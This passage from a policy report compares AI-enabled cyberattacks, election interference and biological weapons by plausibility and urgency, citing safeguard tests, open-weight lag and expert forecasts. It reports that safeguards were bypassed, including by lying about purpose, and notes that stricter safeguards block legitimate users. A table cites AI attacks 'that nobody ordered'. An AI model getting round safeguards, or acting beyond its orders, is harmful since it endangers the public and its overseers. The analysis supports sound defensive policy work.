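These measures make misuse harder but not impossible. AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But getting past safeguards against biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. The longer time would probably stop many casual users, but not a patient group with the right skills. The spies who used Claude in 2025 got past its refusals by lying about the purpose of their work.

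Stricter safeguards also block legitimate users, as Hugging Face discovered. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is meant to solve this by letting vetted security professionals use its models without some of the restrictions. Such checks can work reasonably well for an established company, but a small foreign hospital may struggle to prove its identity during an attack.

The strictest measure is to withhold a model from the public. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview, so it gave access only to selected partners. The United Nations panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. Restricting access gives defenders a head start, but the companies decide who gets it and how long it lasts.

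### What the open-weight lag allows

None of these controls applies once someone has downloaded an open-weight model. The user can remove its refusals, and the developer cannot close an account or take the model back. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models is therefore an important measure of how much time defenders have.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks, and Microsoft puts the lag in coordinating whole attacks at about seven months. If those lags held, open-weight models would have matched the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and would match GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. These dates are extrapolations, and the lag could shrink if a developer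 released a strong model openly or grow if more developers stopped doing so.

Defenders can do some useful work in four months. If a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair and the fix takes another 43 days to install, the whole process takes about two months, so a well-run organisation can finish before open-weight models catch up. Developers can search their most important software first, and security teams can practise against the kind of attack they expect. Restricted release gives defenders more time if they get access before the public does.

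But 43 days is a median, so half of the repairs take longer, and the count starts only when somebody reports the flaw. Four months is too short to clear Anthropic's backlog, replace a hospital's old equipment, pass most laws, build an outbreak warning system or train many new security staff. Each new closed model gives defenders a new lead, but they have to use it while still dealing with the previous model.

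The lag offers less protection against influence operations, because a small open-weight model can already be about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. If the main difficulty is finding an audience, an operator without access to the best closed model loses little.

For biological weapons, a delay of a few months is most useful if governments use it to make screening compulsory and strengthen the later obstacles to making a weapon. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn after release, even if it has helped someone make a pathogen. Developers can leave dangerous biological data out of a model's training, as Evo's did, but others may be able to add it later. Developers therefore have to base the decision to release such a model on tests done beforehand.

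## How the three scenarios compare in plausibility and urgency

An AI-run cyberattack is the most plausible of the three scenarios today, and an AI-made biological weapon is the least. But work on defences against the weapon may need to start just as soon, because some take years to build. Here, *plausibility* means whether a scenario's whole chain of steps could succeed now and which people it would still require. *Urgency* means how soon work on a defence must begin for the defence to be ready in time.

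Suppose a new kind of cyberattack is a year away and the fix takes two months. Defenders could wait ten months and still be ready. If a new biological danger is four years away and the defence takes five years to build, they are already a year late. A low probability makes a defence less valuable but doesn't give anyone more time to build it, so an unlikely event can still be urgent if it would do enough harm.

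Other definitions give a different order. The China-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast it spreads and how much time remains to intervene. It rates crime (including cyberattacks), false information and failures in critical systems as the most pressing. It classes biological misuse as a catastrophic risk, a category with few real incidents, though it recommends that developers test for such dangers before releasing a model. Counting present harm is a sensible way to decide where to send help now, but it works less well for a danger that could be disastrous the first time it occurs.

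### The scenarios side by side

| | Cyberattack | Election interference | Biological or chemical weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most autonomy shown | A complete attack on a well-protected simulated network, and real attacks that nobody ordered | Persuasive conversations and automatic publishing, but not a whole campaign | Design on a computer, and robots that repeat one kind of experiment |
| Last step that needs a person | Collecting the money, or none if the aim is only damage | Setting the purpose and finding an audience | Much of the laboratory work, and release |
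| Who could attempt it | Criminals against weak targets; people with the best models and no safeguards against stronger ones | Almost anyone, but few have a large audience | A state, or a trained and well-equipped group |
| Worst credible harm | Over $10 billion in damage, and deaths if hospitals or power fail | The wrong winner in a close election | An epidemic that kills 100,000 people or more; for chemicals, many deaths in one place |
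| Cost of a failed attempt | Perhaps a few hundred dollars, and some risk of an alarm | Almost nothing for a post, but years until the next election | Weeks of work, materials and a risk of discovery |
| Warning time | Hours or days | Hours for a fake video, longer for a network of accounts | Weeks or months before release, if somebody notices |
| Can the harm be undone? | Mostly, except for deaths and stolen secrets | Rarely, though a court can annul a result | No |

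The evidence of autonomy is strongest for hacking, and it may understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling its Zero Energy findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government and the European Commission. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took down some of the UK Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days. These attacks show that the harm is real, but "AI-assisted" could mean anything from writing an email to running the whole operation.

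The worst cyberattack is harder to estimate. BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* puts the damage from NotPetya, malicious software that spread in 2017, at more than $10 billion. The attack halted the shipping company Maersk for a week. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines a $100 billion attack, which would require cutting off power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, around 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The study finds no single technical obstacle to this. The main limit seems to be attackers' ability to run such a large operation, which groups of AI agents might increase.

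AI has changed who could plan a biological attack more than who could carry one out, and even the change in planning seems recent. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier RAND Corporation exercise in which 45 people planned biological attacks. Teams with a language model did not score significantly higher than teams with only the internet, though today's models would probably help more.

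### What repeated attempts change

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a weakly defended network in three of ten attempts. If every step is equally hard and success at one doesn't affect the next, the success rate per step, s, is:

s = 0.30^(1/32) ≈ 0.963, or 96.3%

A newer version completed the attack in six of ten attempts, twice the earlier rate, which implies that the failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. Small improvements in reliability at each step therefore make a long operation much more likely to succeed.

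An attacker who can try again doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An agent with only a 90% success rate at each step would complete the attack in about 3% of attempts, but it would have the same 97% chance of at least one success after roughly 100 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder Zero Energy network cost $168. At that price, ten attempts would cost $1,680 and 100 would cost $16,800, which a criminal could recover from one modest ransom.

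The steps are probably not equally hard. If they were, an agent with a 30% chance of finishing would complete about 18 steps on average before its first failure. Mythos Preview averaged 22, which suggests that its failures came later in the attack, although ten attempts are too few to rule out luck. The small sample also makes the 30% uncertain. The true rate could plausibly be as low as 7%, in which case there would be only about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

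The attempts may not be independent either. Suppose an agent can always break into three out of ten networks and never into the other seven. It would succeed in 30% of attempts overall, but ten attempts on one of the seven would all fail. Ten attempts on randomly chosen networks would succeed at least once about 97% of the time. Repetition therefore helps a criminal who will accept any victim more than a spy who wants one company's secrets. A defender who notices the first attempt can also make the next one harder.

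Retrying helps much less in a laboratory. In the 2025 trial with beginners, about 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, but one person would need 80 weeks to make them. Someone who lacks a necessary skill might fail every time, though another might learn from the failures. Ten people could work at once, but any of them might tell the police. To illustrate, suppose each attempt carried a 10% chance of discovery. A group would then have only a 35% chance of getting through ten attempts unnoticed. A government has much less to fear from discovery and can keep trying, so this obstacle mainly stops small groups.

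An influence operation has only one chance to affect each election. A foreign government could try again in another country, but it would need a new audience there.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed expert estimates concern epidemics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It also asked 22 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, whose answers were similar. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the experts' median estimates.

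| Situation | Chance in one year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with stronger model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

If the yearly risk stayed constant, the risk over ten years would be about 3% at 0.3% a year and about 14% at 1.5% a year. The last estimate in the table is the most useful for policy because it suggests that safeguards and screening could remove most of the added risk even if AI became very helpful to beginners.

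Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute's next survey gives a reason to doubt that the risk has therefore risen to 1.5%. It began after o3's result and covered 77 people, a different mix of superforecasters and specialists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%, and that it fell to 0.2% after they learned the results of the laboratory trial.

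Forecasters expected AI to acquire expert knowledge much later than it did, but they also thought mid-2025 models would help beginners in the laboratory far more than the models actually did. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than biosecurity experts, and virologists were the least accurate, although the groups were small.

Before the trial results, the middle half of individual estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The question also covers accidental leaks, so accidents unrelated to AI could account for most of the estimate. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed in an earlier tournament about whether a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2050. Experts put the chance at 8% and superforecasters at 1.5%, according to forecasts reproduced in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

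*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped substantially with the rest of an attack. The study equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage, valuing each death at $12 million. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The two sums measure different things, and the larger one depends on abilities that AI has not been shown to provide. But they illustrate how a very unlikely epidemic could do more expected harm than cybercrime that happens every day.

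No similar estimate seems to exist for an AI-run cyberattack. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happened, experts gave it a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then roughly 16%. The forecast covers every cause, but participants most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, and mentioned deliberate weaponisation less often. The 62% cannot be compared directly with the epidemic estimates, because their threshold is 100,000 deaths rather than 50.

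Participants in the same survey predicted that reported cybercrime losses would reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause. Much of the predicted increase could therefore come from fraud rather than from agents breaking into networks.

Researchers have tried to estimate the cyber risk step by step, but they lack experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts to estimate AI's contribution in only one of its risk models, on ransomware against smaller companies, and used language models to simulate experts for the rest. It warns that rare disasters may account for much of the expected harm, so a typical attack is a poor guide to total harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) still lists as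 an open question whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much AI helps with one step of an attack.

*Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The users gave it a 1% chance, and it did not happen. The forecast is little help in judging how plausible the scenario is, because the same outcome would have been likely even if the true chance had been 10%.

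The evidence on elections is thinner still. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, would become authoritarian by 2040. Participants who expected more authoritarian governments cited surveillance, censorship and repression. A government can do all of these without an AI changing anyone's vote, so the 25% figure is not an estimate of election interference.

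### The International AI Safety Report's judgements

Yoshua Bengio also chairs a separate scientific assessment, which began after an international summit in 2023 and drew on more than 100 experts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed evidence published before December 2025. Bengio and his colleagues do not rank the three dangers, but they are much more confident about some than others.

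They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers use AI, but could not tell whether it had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall. Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack. They attributed this to AI losing track of its progress in long operations and failing to recover from simple errors. The 2026 tests have made that explanation largely out of date, at least for networks that nobody is actively defending. When the report came out, Chris Anley of the security company NCC Group said that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*. Attackers were already using AI to do more with less skill.

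On influence, the assessment describes real cases of AI manipulation but finds little evidence that it is widespread or works better than human-made material. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. The assessment adds that getting material in front of people often costs more than making it, which supports the argument about scarce attention.

Researchers report that AI matches or beats experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but they could not tell how much physical barriers still hold people back. This is partly because a realistic study of weapons work could break national laws or international treaties, so researchers substitute harmless tasks. Evidence about weapons will therefore probably remain more indirect than evidence about hacking, even if governments wait longer.

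The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, also avoided choosing between the scenarios. Its September 2026 report names cyberattacks, democratic instability, and chemical and biological misuse among five priority threats, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*.

### How each view would rank them

People who hold each of the three views would probably agree that hacking is the most plausible scenario. They would disagree more about urgency, particularly about biological weapons.

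Bengio and Amodei would probably treat hacking and biological weapons as about equally urgent. Hacking is urgent mainly because there is so little warning time. Bengio told Transformer that AI's ability to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block it. With biological weapons, the main concern is that nobody can undo the harm. Bengio and Amodei would probably rank election interference third because the evidence that it changes votes is weak, although Maria Ressa, who has warned about AI swarms, might rank it higher.

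Narayanan and Kapoor would rank hacking as clearly the most plausible of the three threats. They give most weight to the last step that needs a person, and a hacker who wants only to cause damage may already be able to skip it. A weapon still needs laboratory work and an influence campaign still needs an audience, so both seem less plausible to them. But they want governments to strengthen DNA screening now, whether or not an AI-made weapon is close.

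Kratsios would also start with hacking, but for a reason closer to Bengio's. An organisation with only hours to respond needs its own tools and staff, because an international body could not act for it in that time. Elections would come last on this view, since each country already has laws on political speech. Biological weapons fit this view least well, because the best warning may come from a laboratory or supplier in another country. India would probably add a row to the table for who can obtain defensive tools.

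New laboratory evidence could change where biological weapons fall in these rankings. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of beginners with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. If 25% succeeded with AI and still 5% without it, their median estimate of the yearly outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Such a result would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for ranking weapons well below hacking. A result near 7% would strengthen their reason, but would not shorten the time needed to build a defence.
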